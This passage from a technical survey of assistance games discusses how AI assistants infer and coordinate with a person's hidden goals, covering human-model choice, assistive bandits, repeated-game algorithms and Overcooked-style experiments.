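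The inaccurate model does better here because its error happens to cancel the assistant's mistaken assumption that the dishes were equally likely. Six of the nine people wanted salad. If the assistant had started from the right proportions, the accurate model would have given the right answer. So when the assistant's other assumptions may be wrong, prediction scores alone aren't enough for a designer to choose a human model for inferring goals. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' method of choosing a human model by the assistants it produced as well as by its predictions.

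A person may also still be finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant that helps someone who learns about her options by trying them. An assistant with the correct model of how she learns improved results for most simulated learners. But an assistant that treated a learner as someone who already knew what she wanted, apart from occasional mistakes, could do worse than no assistant.

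#### Average score or control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the worry about misread signals by arguing that a robot that looks for signals gives the person more control. It responds more strongly to what she does, so she can steer it towards any of her goals once she knows how it reacts. In the four-block example, the literal robot earns more with people who aren't signalling, but it gives anyone who wants the low shape no way to get it.

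The choice between the two robots therefore depends partly on how often people will use the assistant. Someone who uses it once may never discover that her first block is a signal, but a daily user could learn this after one spoiled shape and then control the result. Milli and Dragan suggest the related approach of making robots easier for people to teach, perhaps by keeping the robots simpler.

### Agreeing on a code over many rounds

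A pair that plays repeatedly can also build a code from scratch. Suppose the person and the assistant begin with opposite readings of the two counters. The first dish is wrong, and both of them know it. If both switch readings, their readings are still opposite and they fail again. If only the assistant switches, they succeed from the second round onwards.

The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for repeated assistance games rely on a similar division of labour. In each round, the human side of the algorithm works out a plan for both players, follows its own half and changes plans only rarely. The assistant doesn't know the plan. It learns from the rewards which response to each human action works best, and it has to notice when this changes. The pair's total shortfall is then at most

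(shortfall of the joint plans) + (cost to the assistant of keeping up with changes of plan),

plus a small term for the chance that the plans change more often than expected. The assistant's part can use any learning algorithm that is good at following a moving target, so its designer doesn't need to know exactly how the person chooses her plans.

The assistant's policy can be treated as a menu that pairs each human action with a response, so the human side doesn't have to check every joint plan, which would be infeasible. Whatever her goal, the person picks the item that suits it best. Adding an item never hurts, and it helps less when the menu already has many good choices. Problems with this kind of diminishing returns have efficient approximate solutions, which gives the guarantee of about 63% of the best possible reward.

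In fictitious co-play, too, the partners stay fixed while the agent adapts to them. The theory gives a reason to expect this to work for hidden goals as well, but it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, so in practice the person would have to rate each result honestly. The person's goals may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The theory also models the person as a learning algorithm that sticks to its plans far longer than most people would.

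### Which lessons carry over

The need for a realistic model of the person carries over from known-goal games. Training with an ideal partner produced poor teammates in Overcooked and poor assistants in the building game, while imitating a few recordings helped in both. So does training a best response to the human model, although PPO, which was good enough for Overcooked, was not good enough for the building game. When the goal is unknown, the model must also capture how people's moves depend on what they want. Models cloned from Overcooked recordings couldn't learn this, because everyone in the recordings was making the same soup for the same points.

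Practice with varied partners carries over only in part. A pool for Overcooked contains partners with different routes and levels of skill. An assistant also needs practice with people who pursue different goals and who show the same goal in different ways. A pool of cooks who all clear a random counter would provide neither kind of practice. Hidden-utility self-play gives its partners different preferences, but it doesn't reward the agent for satisfying them. In the ring-shaped kitchen where one cook sees the recipe and can give up some reward to reveal it, Gessler and colleagues' fictitious co-play agents averaged 86 points with copies of themselves and 6 with agents from other training runs. Ordinary self-play agents did worse between runs, averaging −12, but 6 points is still less than the reward for one correct dish. The fictitious co-play pool was fairly small, so a larger one might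 do better. Starting self-play from more varied states didn't help in this kitchen, where those agents averaged −16 between runs.

Research on conventions also needs extending to assistants that don't know the goal. In Coordination Ring, clashing habits show up within a few steps. But an assistant that misreads a signal may not find out until it has served the wrong dish, and if it never sees the person's reward, it may not find out even then. Methods that base the meaning of actions on plain facts, such as off-belief learning, look promising because a correction or a useful first step can be understood without a private code. However, an untrained person hasn't agreed to interpret moves this way.

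These studies leave several other lessons untested. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each assistant with a single human model, so their results don't show whether training with a varied pool would have produced a better assistant. They also didn't test whether an agent that has already learned to coordinate in a shared kitchen or building site would learn to infer goals faster. Each participant built with the assistant only once, which left little time for the mutual adaptation that Overcooked researchers have observed between people. Someone who used an assistant for months would learn what it responds to, and her moves would no longer mean what they meant in the recordings.
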